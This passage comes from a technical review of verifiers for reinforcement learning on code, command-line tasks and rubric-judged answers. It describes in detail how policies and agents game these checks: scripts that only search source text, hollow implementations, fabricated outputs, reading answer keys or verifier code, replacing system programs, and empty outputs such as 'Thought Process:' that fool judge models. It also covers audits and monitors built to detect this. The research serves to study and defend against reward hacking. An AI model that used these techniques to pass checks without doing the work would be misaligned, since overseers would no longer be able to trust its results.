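Wang and colleagues call this self-collusion. The usual precaution is to hide the program from the test writer, but the resulting tests are general and may miss a particular program's bugs. Wang and colleagues take this precaution in their self-play baseline, so their results don't show how much a model would collude without it.

In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) describe two other ways to train models to write tests. CURE trains code writing and test writing together without reference code. UTRL trains two models against each other, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote better tests than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1.

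### Code-A1: separate models with opposed rewards

Code-A1 trains a code writer and a test writer separately, starting both from the same Qwen2.5-Coder checkpoint. The code writer gets a higher reward when its programs pass the tests, and the test writer gets a higher reward when they fail. Writing an easy test no longer raises the test writer's reward, so it can safely see the program it is trying to break.

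A test writer rewarded only when programs fail its tests could write wrong expected answers. The system therefore runs each input on a reference solution. If the expected answer is wrong, the test counts as invalid in the test writer's reward, but the system keeps the input and substitutes the reference solution's output. Half of the test writer's reward is for validity and half for difficulty. The system also stores tests that earlier programs failed and runs new programs on them to catch old bugs that return.

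In one example, a function must find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. A faulty program passed all the fixed tests even though it could return the same set more than once. After training, the test writer produced the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposes the mistake.

The table gives average scores on three programming benchmarks. The fixed-test baseline uses the tests that came with the training problems.

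| Model size | Untrained | Fixed tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 leads at every model size, but its lead over fixed tests is at most about one percentage point, and at 7 billion parameters it is small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues describe the fixed tests as human-annotated, but the 9,688 training problems come from KodCode, which is described as a synthetic dataset in its own title. The comparison is therefore probably between two kinds of model-written tests, and provides little evidence about how either compares with tests written by people.

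Code-A1 also needs a reference solution for every problem, and in a synthetic dataset a model probably wrote that too. If the reference solution to the calendar problem used the real-world rule, the system would change a right answer for 1900 into a wrong one. In one experiment, the test writer supplied only inputs, and the reference solution supplied all the expected answers. The smallest model's average coding score barely changed, from 56.95% to 56.59%, which shows how much the method depends on the reference.

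### ACE: inputs without expected answers

A test can detect some failures without an expected answer. A program that crashes or never finishes on a legal input is wrong, whatever it should have printed. *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) trains a model to find inputs that cause such failures.

In each round, the model writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs for a problem. An input counts as good if it breaks some programs but not all. If every program fails, the system discards the input because it may be invalid, though this can also discard a difficult valid input that exposes a bug in all 16 programs. The model then trains on its best programs and learns to prefer the good inputs.

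Five rounds of ACE raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved on the first attempt from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, and from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE scored 33.2% on LiveCodeBench and 24.0% on CodeContests. Qwen3-4B scored far higher than CURE's model on CodeContests even before ACE training, so differences between the starting models may explain much of ACE's lead on that benchmark. CURE's 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than ACE's on MBPP, at 29.5% to 28.8%.

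In one experiment, replacing the trained test writer with a random one lowered the CodeContests score from 34.8% to 30.7%. But the main results list 46.7% for what appears to be the same model after the same training, so it is hard to say how much the trained inputs contributed.

Huang and colleagues say that the training loop needs no reference code, but it does need fixed tests with expected answers, because a program can enter the training set only if it passes at least 80% of them. Without those tests, the system would accept any program that finishes normally, including one that calls 1900 an ordinary year in the fictional calendar. The fixed tests come from CodeContests, which contains many illegal inputs. ACE's developers also acknowledge the risk that a model could learn to wrap its programs in code that catches every error, which hides the crash and leaves the bug in place.

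### Rewarding correct tests before difficult ones

A useful test must have the right expected answer and make a wrong program fail. A weak test writer rarely achieves both, so a reward that requires both gives it almost nothing to learn from. Xu and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, splits the training into two stages.

In the first stage, a test earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution produces its expected answer and the test is not a copy of an example in the problem statement. The second stage begins when about 75% of the tests meet this standard. The model now receives a program known to be wrong, and its test earns 1 only if the reference solution passes and the wrong program fails. These programs come from the model's own recent attempts, so the tests target its current mistakes.

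One model writes both programs and tests, but only the dataset's tests determine the reward for programs, so the model can't raise that reward by writing easy tests. After training, the model also uses the tests it generates to choose among several programs it has written for a problem, keeping the one that passes the most.

The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on TACO's evaluation problems. The last column is the share it solved when it chose among 16 programs using one generated test per program.

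| Training | One program | Best of 16 by its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63% | 5.78% |
| Reinforcement learning on programs only | 11.16% | 11.92% |
| Reinforcement learning on tests only | 7.85% | 15.35% |
| Both, in two stages | 12.31% | 20.52% |

Learning to write tests improved the model's programs by about one point over training on programs alone, but it improved the model's choice among programs far more. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 24.09% to 35.35% when it used its own tests to choose, compared with 31.11% when a separate reward model chose. In a separate comparison, the larger model also used one dataset test per problem to choose, and stopping at the first-stage reward lowered its result from 39.40% to 36.70%.

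A few trusted tests can still be more useful than many generated ones. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.01% of the problems when it used its own tests to choose among 32 programs. It solved 45.99% when it used only the public tests, about 2.6 per problem, and 46.15% when it used both kinds.

Training required a reference solution and at least 50 dataset tests for each problem, and only 6,318 of TACO's 25,433 problems remained after filtering. The reference solutions are submissions that pass all of TACO's tests, but those tests also accept some wrong programs. Xu and colleagues leave training without verified solutions to future work. They suggest checking tests with other models or by their consistency, but this would bring back the problem of shared errors.

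## Generated repository tasks and whole environments

A merged pull request (a code change proposed on GitHub and accepted into the project) supplies much of what a newly invented problem lacks. If it fixes a bug, it often links to a description of the bug and contains both the repair and new tests. A pipeline can use the description as the instruction and the repair as the reference solution. The pipeline still needs a container (a packaged system with the project's software installed) and a script that runs the tests and turns the result into a reward, and language models now build both. In other pipelines, a model writes the whole environment, including the reference solution, which brings back the oracle problem.

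### From a merged change to a training task

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team made 807,693 tasks from pull requests to about 53,000 projects. The team collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. It removed very large changes and changes without tests, and favoured those linked to a bug report, which left about a million.

Suppose a website's login page rejects e-mail addresses that contain a plus sign. A developer corrects the login code and adds a test that logs in with such an address. A language model splits this change into a fix patch with the corrected code and a test patch with the new test. The pipeline then restores the project to its state before the fix and applies only the test patch, so the project contains both the bug and the new test.

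A building agent, a language model with access to a command line, then installs whatever the project needs and writes an evaluation script. The script's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, indicates success or failure and becomes the reward. The script can run the developer's own test, but if that test has no simple way to start, the agent may write a new one. The 807,693 tasks therefore include both human-written tests run from a generated script and tests written entirely by a model.

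The agent can apply or remove the fix patch. The pipeline keeps a script only if it fails without the fix and passes with it. Otherwise the agent sees the result and tries again, up to a limit such as 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, these retries raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

The fail-before, pass-after condition rules out a script that always passes or always fails, and it shows that the script's result depends on something in the fix. But like Prime Intellect's validation, it covers only two versions of the project. If no test uses a wrong password, a policy could pass by making the login page let everyone in. A correct repair could also fail, for instance because the developer's test calls a helper function that exists only in the original fix.

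Even after a project is restored to its old state, its version history may still contain the later repair. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team deletes commits made after the pull request and turns off network access for tasks that don't need it.

### Scripts that never run the code

A script can meet the condition without testing the program's behavior. In one case from Chen and colleagues, the building agent wrote a script for a bug in a Scala project. The script searched the source files for code that the fix adds, so it failed on the old version and passed on the new one, as required. It never compiled or ran the program. A repair that contained the expected text but still had the bug would have earned full reward.

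To catch such scripts, the Qwen team used a language model as a detector that reads each script the agent proposes. If the script only searches text, the attempt counts as a failure and the agent has to try again. The team also measured how often different models write such scripts, using 320 pull requests across eight groups of programming languages. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

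| Building model | Scripts that met the condition | Scripts that also passed the detector | Share of condition-meeting scripts that the detector rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.62% | 75.62% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.00% | 77.81% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-Next-80A3, trained for this job | 82.50% | 78.44% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.50% | 69.69% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 55.62% | 48.75% | 12.4% |

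Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a script of this kind for 32 of the 320 pull requests. It would have been the best builder in the table if the fail-before, pass-after condition had been the only criterion. The team trained its own model on successful builds that the detector had not flagged, which probably helps explain that model's lower rate.

These counts depend on how the detector classifies scripts. It looks for scripts that search text instead of running a build or a test. A script that runs the program but checks something irrelevant is harder to recognise, because relevance depends on the instruction.

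### When the instruction and the tests disagree

Neither validation run uses the instruction, so a task can pass both even if its tests have little to do with what the instruction requires.

Pull requests often cause this problem because the developers who wrote them knew things that the bug report leaves out. *The Verification Horizon* describes instructions only a few words long, and others that refer to private Slack discussions. Some tests check functions unrelated to the described task. Others expect output with a typo because the original program printed the typo.

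A mismatch between a task's description and its tests can make correct work fail, let incomplete work pass, or do both in the same task. For example, a bug report might list three problems while the tests cover only one of them and also require a new function name that the report doesn't mention.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their finished dataset still contains vague descriptions, unsuitable containers and misaligned tests. *daVinci-Env* (2026) built 45,320 environments from about 12,800 repositories, then applied a strict filter that removed trivial tasks and tasks whose pull request didn't match the bug report, leaving roughly 10,000. These figures combine both kinds of removal, so they don't show how many tasks were mismatched.

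Trainers are likely to run into these tasks when they look for hard ones. The Qwen team, which uses a judge model to filter tasks by quality, found far more low-quality tasks among those its model never solved than among those it usually solved. If one attempt in 64 at such a task guesses an undocumented function name, GRPO strongly reinforces that attempt, whether or not the rest of its code is good.

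### One generator for the whole environment

Repository pipelines at least start from a repair that a maintainer accepted. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the repair too. It takes an existing command-line task and rewrites the instruction, data files, reference solution, tests and container together, because changing only the instruction would leave tests that no longer match it.

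The system first decides how to change the task. It lets the policy attempt the original several times and calculates the average reward, p̂. It can then make the task harder, make it easier or vary it at about the same difficulty. For each of these it can develop the same task further (in depth) or move to a related one (in breadth). For each of the six combinations, it predicts the new pass rate and gives the prediction a score F:

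$$\tilde{p} = \hat{p} + \Delta\gamma, \qquad F = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde{p} - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

Δ is −0.25 for a harder task, +0.25 for an easier one and 0 for a variation. γ is 1 for a change in depth and 0.65 for a change in breadth. The system keeps the predicted pass rate between 0 and 1, and the score is highest at 50%. If the policy passes a task 90% of the time, a harder version in depth has a predicted pass rate of 65% and scores 0.75, while a variation scores only 0.14, so the system would ask for the harder version. Δ and γ are fixed guesses used to rank the options, and the real change in difficulty may differ.

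Errors in the old tests affect this choice, because p̂ is an average of rewards. If the policy passes a task 90% of the time through a gap in the tests, the system treats the task as easy and requests a harder version, which may have the same gap.

A new environment enters training if it passes checks of its format and container and its reference solution earns a reward of 1. This shows that the container works and that at least one submission can pass, but not that the tests reject anything, because a test suite that accepts every submission would also give the reference solution a reward of 1. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues print doesn't include a run with an empty submission, which would expose such a suite.

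The reward also doesn't show that the reference solution follows the instruction. Suppose the instruction is to delete log files older than 30 days, except those that record an error. If the model leaves the exception out of both the solution and the tests, the solution deletes every old file, the tests check that every old file is gone, and the reward is 1. Correct work then fails if the sample data include an old file that records an error. Without such a file in the data, the tests can't detect work that ignores the exception.

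The prompt forbids requirements that appear only in the tests, but a model can still add them by mistake, and the check on the reference solution won't reveal them. Wu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 of the environments, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 73.4% to 77.1%. This gain doesn't measure how many tasks were faulty, because useful training data can still contain faulty tasks.

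Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, use a pipeline to turn material such as Stack Overflow questions and data-science notebooks into 4,567 command-line environments. One agent drafts a task, and another writes its container, instruction, solution and tests. Every test must fail on the untouched container and pass after the reference solution runs.

These two checks still miss assumptions that the solution and the tests share. If the tests require a file name that the instruction never mentions, the reference solution still passes because the same agent wrote both and used that name. Shen and colleagues describe this as a common fault, so they use a judge model to classify each task that no attempt passed as either too hard or badly designed. This step removed 94 tasks, about 2%.

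This review finds only tests that are too strict, because a task with lax tests produces passing attempts and so never reaches the judge. The reward in *SETA* is the fraction of tests passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all. With ten tests, passing nine earns 0.9 and passing all ten earns 1.2. Partial credit raised the share of tasks whose attempts earned different rewards from 49% to 86%, which gives GRPO more to compare. But it also makes individual lax tests more important, because each one an attempt passes adds to its reward even if the attempt fails other tests.

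*Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a pipeline with no human annotation. It generates a task description, a container and tests, then filters the candidates using solutions. The filter discarded about half and kept 3,255. The pipeline behind *Envs-FORGE* had a similar yield, accepting 100 environments out of roughly 200 attempted. A high rejection rate shows that the generator often fails, but it doesn't show that the remaining tasks are good. A filter that requires a working solution even favours lax tests, since these are the easiest to pass.

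Other pipelines try to start from something known to work. Wu and colleagues describe CLI-Gym, which breaks a healthy container, so the original state shows what a successful repair should restore. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) rebuilds the workspaces in which agents carried out earlier tasks and generates new tasks in them. It also describes RST, a method that repeatedly lengthens the solutions of verified tasks and adjusts the instruction, tests and environment to match. A fault that verification missed in one task could then spread to every task derived from it.

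### A security task that rewards no repair

Hugging Face's Repo2RLEnv converts code repositories into training tasks. Its team reported a security-patch task that gave full reward without any fix. According to the tool's PyPI page, each task has either an executable test or a stored copy of the original change, and the reward can be a submission's similarity to that copy.

Suppose a security task asks a model to patch a web server that lets visitors read files outside its public folder. The project's older tests request ordinary public files, which the server delivers with or without the patch. If the verifier runs only these tests, a model that changes nothing earns full reward. Running the tests on the unpatched server would expose the problem immediately.

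The developers might also have added a test that calls a new function from the patch. This test fails on the old server because the function doesn't exist, and passes on the repaired one, so the task now meets the fail-before, pass-after condition. But if the test checks only that the function handles a normal address, a submission can pass with a function that blocks nothing and leaves the hole open.

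Security repairs are especially prone to this because normal use looks the same before and after the repair. A useful test has to attempt the forbidden access and check that the server refuses it. Comparing the submission with the original change is not enough, because a submission can match nearly every line and still lack the condition that blocks the access.

### Wrong patches on repository benchmarks

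The audit of SWE-bench Verified that Gupta and Joshi cite is Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches that would pass the existing tests, then ran each patch in the task's own container. A task counted as hackable if at least one patch passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, this happened for 14 of 49 tasks. Nine of these came in the first round, and five in two further rounds in which the model could use the logs of its failed attempts. On R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, Rajan sampled 20 and allowed one attempt each. Sixteen attempts gave a usable result, and in four of those a wrong patch passed. Prime Intellect's validation had kept 4,522 of 4,578 R2E-Gym tasks, so a task can pass that validation and still accept a wrong patch.

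The samples are small, so the true rates are uncertain. The 95% interval is about 18% to 42% for 14 of 49, and about 10% to 50% for 4 of 16. All 14 hackable SWE-bench tasks came from two of its 12 projects, astropy and django. The stated criterion confirms that a patch passes, but relies on Claude having followed the instruction to make the patch wrong, so a patch that was correct by accident would count as an exploit.

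Rajan also looked at 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, the models passed hackable ones 14 percentage points more often than the others. This gap would be expected if some of the passing patches were wrong, but tasks with weak tests may also be easier in ways that the human ratings missed. Rajan reports a narrow interval for the gap, from 11.8 to 16.5 points, because there were many models. All 134 were compared on the same 49 tasks, however, so the interval understates the uncertainty about other tasks.

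Neither result cleanly measures generated tests. The projects' own developers wrote the SWE-bench tests. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes its tasks as synthetically curated, so models may have written some of the tests, but Rajan doesn't report separate rates for the two kinds.

### Exploits in command-line tasks

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of command-line tasks, and it covers both human-written and generated tests. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the instructions for 1,860 different tasks from five collections and told the models to look for ways to pass without doing the work. After more than 40,000 attempts, the researchers had 395 suspicious tasks, which they attacked again, confirming 331 as hackable.

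The table adds Rajan's results to theirs. Some tasks appear in more than one Terminal-Bench collection.

| Collection | Who wrote the tests | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The projects' developers | 14 of 49 (29%) |
| R2E-Gym | Unclear, possibly both people and models | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Terminal-Bench, original | Mostly people | 36 of 233 (15%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Mostly people | 14 of 89 (16%) |
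| Terminal-Bench-Pro | Probably people | 48 of 200 (24%) |
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | Probably people | 9 of 70 (13%) |
| SETA, version of January 2026 | A language model | 241 of 1,376 (18%) |

The authorship of the Terminal-Bench collections is less certain than the table may suggest. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, say that people typically write agent benchmark verifiers by hand, but they are describing such benchmarks in general. The SETA version in the audit is also older and smaller than the dataset that Shen and colleagues released in July.

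Two later papers give different totals. Zhong and colleagues count 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, or 16%. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, count 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. Both are probably recounts of one set of attacks, because both papers report the same three attacking models and the same 3,632 successful exploits as *Terminal Wrench*. The 1,968 figure counts tasks twice if they appear in two collections. With 1,860 as the denominator, Zhong and colleagues' rate becomes 17%.

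The whole increase from 323 to 409 comes from the Terminal-Bench collections, where the count rose from 85 to 171. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, it rose from 13 of the 89 tasks to 47, for unclear reasons. The count for SETA stayed at 238.

| Count | SETA, 1,376 tasks | Terminal-Bench collections, 484 different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 238 (17%) | 85 (18%) |
| Zeng and colleagues | 238 (17%) | 171 (35%) |

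On either count, the generated tests were no easier to exploit than the mostly human-written ones, which is some evidence against generated verifiers being unusually weak. But the collections contain different kinds of tasks, and a test may be harder to exploit simply because its task is simpler. Human-written tests are also a low standard for comparison. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review.

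The audit measures whether a task has a gap that these models could find, so the percentages don't show how often a model would cheat without being asked to. Even when told to find a shortcut, Claude Opus 4.6 did the task properly in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts in the final dataset, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 2,163.

Stronger models find more of these gaps. Before repairing many of the tasks, Zeng and colleagues attacked the original versions with Gemini 3.1 Pro and two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They used 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that a weaker model could solve honestly. In at least one of three attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 37% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 69%, and Claude Opus 5 exploited 87%. When Gemini could read the verifier's code, its share rose to 95%. The counts of 323 and 409 from early 2026 are therefore better read as lower limits.

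In most of the 3,632 exploits, the agent didn't tamper with the grader. About 62% were hollow implementations, which pass the tests but contain no meaningful logic. The agent made up the expected output in 29%, read the verifier or an answer key in 15%, and replaced system programs or libraries in 12%. An exploit can belong to several of these classes.

Many of the gaps come from checking a sign of success instead of the result. Zeng and colleagues describe a verifier that checked a configuration file for a required setting and accepted it inside a comment, where it has no effect. In another task, a script had to diagnose failing disks from their health data, but the names of the sample files revealed the diagnosis, so a script could pass without using the data.

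A single task can have several such gaps. One SETA task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The attacking models found three ways to pass without a working display: faking the installed software, the running process, or the program that reports the available resolutions.

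## Rubrics and judges supplied by language models

For many tasks, such as writing a medical explanation, writing an essay or laying out a web page, no test can decide whether an output is good, because there is no single correct result to compare it with. For these tasks, a language model can write a rubric for each prompt, and a judge model decides which criteria an output meets. The training program combines these decisions into one reward, which GRPO uses in the same way as a test result.

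Suppose a parent asks how to treat a toddler's fever, and a model writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States a paracetamol dose by body weight and the maximum number of doses per day | 5 |
| Lists the warning signs that call for a doctor | 3 |
| Suggests giving fluids | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for young children | −4 |

For each criterion k with weight w_k, the judge returns g_k = 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

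$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer that meets the first two criteria, omits the fluids and doesn't mention aspirin scores (5 + 3 + 4) / 14, or 0.86. An empty answer scores 0.29, because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

This reward can go wrong because of the judge or the rubric. If an answer gives the dose but not the daily maximum, and the judge still counts the first criterion as met, the judge has misapplied a good criterion, and a better judge would fix the problem. A better judge would not help with an answer that gives ten times the safe dose. That answer can earn full reward even when the judge applies the rubric exactly, because no criterion requires the dose to be correct.

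### Judges that accept an answer with no content

A judge can accept bad outputs even when it is given the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this problem was discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's output, and checked whether the output matched the reference. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting. Its outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

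The team then tested ten such outputs on a range of judges, using questions from five benchmarks. Some were stock phrases, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The table shows each judge's average acceptance rate and its highest rate for any one output on any one benchmark.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
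|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1, an OpenAI reasoning model | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to reject such outputs | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The judge's worst case matters more for training than its average, because a policy needs only one phrase that works. If a policy solves 30% of its problems honestly, answering with only a phrase that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns twice as much reward. Models often begin their answers with such phrases, so the policy only has to stop writing after one.

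Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on 500 real model answers agreed closely with human verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The model that wrote those answers was trying to solve the problems, so few of them would have consisted of only a colon.

Larger judges were sometimes easier to fool. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models best combined accuracy with resistance to empty answers, while the 32- and 72-billion models accepted more of them. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a vote over five verdicts lowered the 72-billion model's average rate of accepting empty answers from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge, so that it saw only the output and the reference answer, worked better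 for mathematics. It lowered the 72-billion model's rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions.

Retraining the judge had the largest effect. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting Master-RM judges rejected nearly all the empty answers and remained about as accurate as before on real ones. But the team tested these judges only on fixed outputs, not against a policy searching for new weaknesses.

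All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may reject these particular phrases, but they could still accept others.

### Weaknesses that a policy finds during training

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Li, Wu and Liu looked for such weaknesses. Five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, though the runs differed only in their random seed. Within about 170 steps, most of the collapsed policies had settled on submitting an empty output. The policies came across this output without anyone choosing it as an attack, and training made it more common because the judge accepted it.

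The researchers then trained the judge to reject inputs known to fool it. This cut the average number of false positives during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. But a new search still found inputs that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

Using a judge that reasons before its verdict may only hide reward exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge, which the researchers had set aside to measure true quality. One policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on a model-judged creative-writing benchmark. If the same tricks work on the gold judge, the training reward and the measured quality rise together, so comparing them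 doesn't reveal the exploitation.

An agent found another weakness in the verifier of Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta in which agents use a simulated smartphone to send messages, book cabs and update calendars. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaia2* that the verifier compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of correct actions that people wrote. It requires an exact match for fixed values, such as a contact's identifier, and uses a judge model for free text, such as the wording of a message. During reinforcement learning, an agent filled its answers with code-like text until the judge accepted them. The developers added a check that stopped this, and the published verifier includes checks against hacking.

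Exact rules limit what an agent can gain by fooling the judge. On 450 trajectories (records of an agent's actions) that people had labelled, a judge model alone had a precision of 0.53, while the full verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. The verifier also checks the order and timing of actions, so these figures don't show how much the checks against hacking contributed. It depends on people having written down the correct actions, which isn't possible for an essay.

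### Planting a bias to see when a policy finds it

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's many biases a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a known one. A judge model scores each output against the rubric. A second judge, which uses the same underlying model, checks only whether the output has a particular feature, such as praise for itself. The reward is

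$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The policy learns from the total, but the researchers record both parts and can see when they separate.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Each planted bias favoured certain wording, a certain format, a certain tone or self-praise. The policy exploited the biases for wording and self-praise on both datasets, the one for format only on VerInstruct and the one for tone only on HealthBench. In these six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The models also did worse than models trained without a planted bias on benchmarks for the skill being trained.

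Some of the affected models showed no decline on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect the models' tricks also misled the judge there.

Exploitation began at step 68 in the earliest run and step 478 in the latest. To explain the difference, the researchers measured how often good and bad outputs had the favoured feature during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. Suppose 40% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones have it. The odds are 0.4/0.6 for good outputs and 0.2/0.8 for bad ones, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good outputs, where training already reinforces it. Higher ratios went with earlier exploitation, although six runs are only weak evidence of a pattern.

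Once exploitation began, the policy's use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time even when prompted for it directly, so a stronger policy might have exploited that bias faster.

These runs show how exploitation develops, but not how often it happens with an ordinary judge. A bonus of 0.5 is large in an experiment where any output with a rubric score above 0.5 counts as a success. The unbiased score also comes from a judge model, which may have biases of its own.

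The team also built an agent that reads training records to find the step where exploitation began. It receives each prompt, output, total score and rubric, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late outputs, proposes possible shortcuts, measures how common they are at different steps, and narrows down the starting point. Gupta and Joshi report that it flagged all six affected runs.

The monitoring agent also located the starting point more accurately than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, even when both used the same underlying model. A simpler monitor that examined reasoning step by step missed three of the six runs. But each run had a single planted bias, while a real judge has several mixed together. All six runs also contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the monitoring agent would raise a false alarm.

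### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the natural errors of judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. Each run used either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or the open model GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

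Before training, the team compared both judges with the panel's majority vote. The percentages are shares of all the criteria that the judges checked.

| Judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly refused, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly refused, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. During training, the weak judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off.

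To see what the policy was learning, the team looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without rising. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth under the weak judge on the medical prompts.

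The share could grow even if the policy didn't cheat more, because once genuine improvement slows, fewer of the new credits are correct and the judge's random errors make up more of the total. But the policy trained with the weak medical judge also got worse on an outside benchmark, HealthBench. It peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

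The team used GPT-5.4 to sort by cause more than 53,000 criteria that judges had wrongly marked as met. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some, like the missing daily maximum in the fever example. In 35%, the judge counted something that the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted an answer that made a related but different claim or only addressed the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three causes accounted for nearly the same proportions of each judge's errors. This fits the evidence that different models make similar mistakes, and suggests that adding a second judge may not catch them.

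Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how probable the same answers are when it sees only the prompt. The difference, averaged over all answers, is

$$\Delta = \text{average}\left(\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The weak judge's score was highest at or near the end of training, so it gave no sign that the policy had stopped improving.

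### Rubrics that leave out what matters

The answers got worse even when the policy was trained with the strong medical judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

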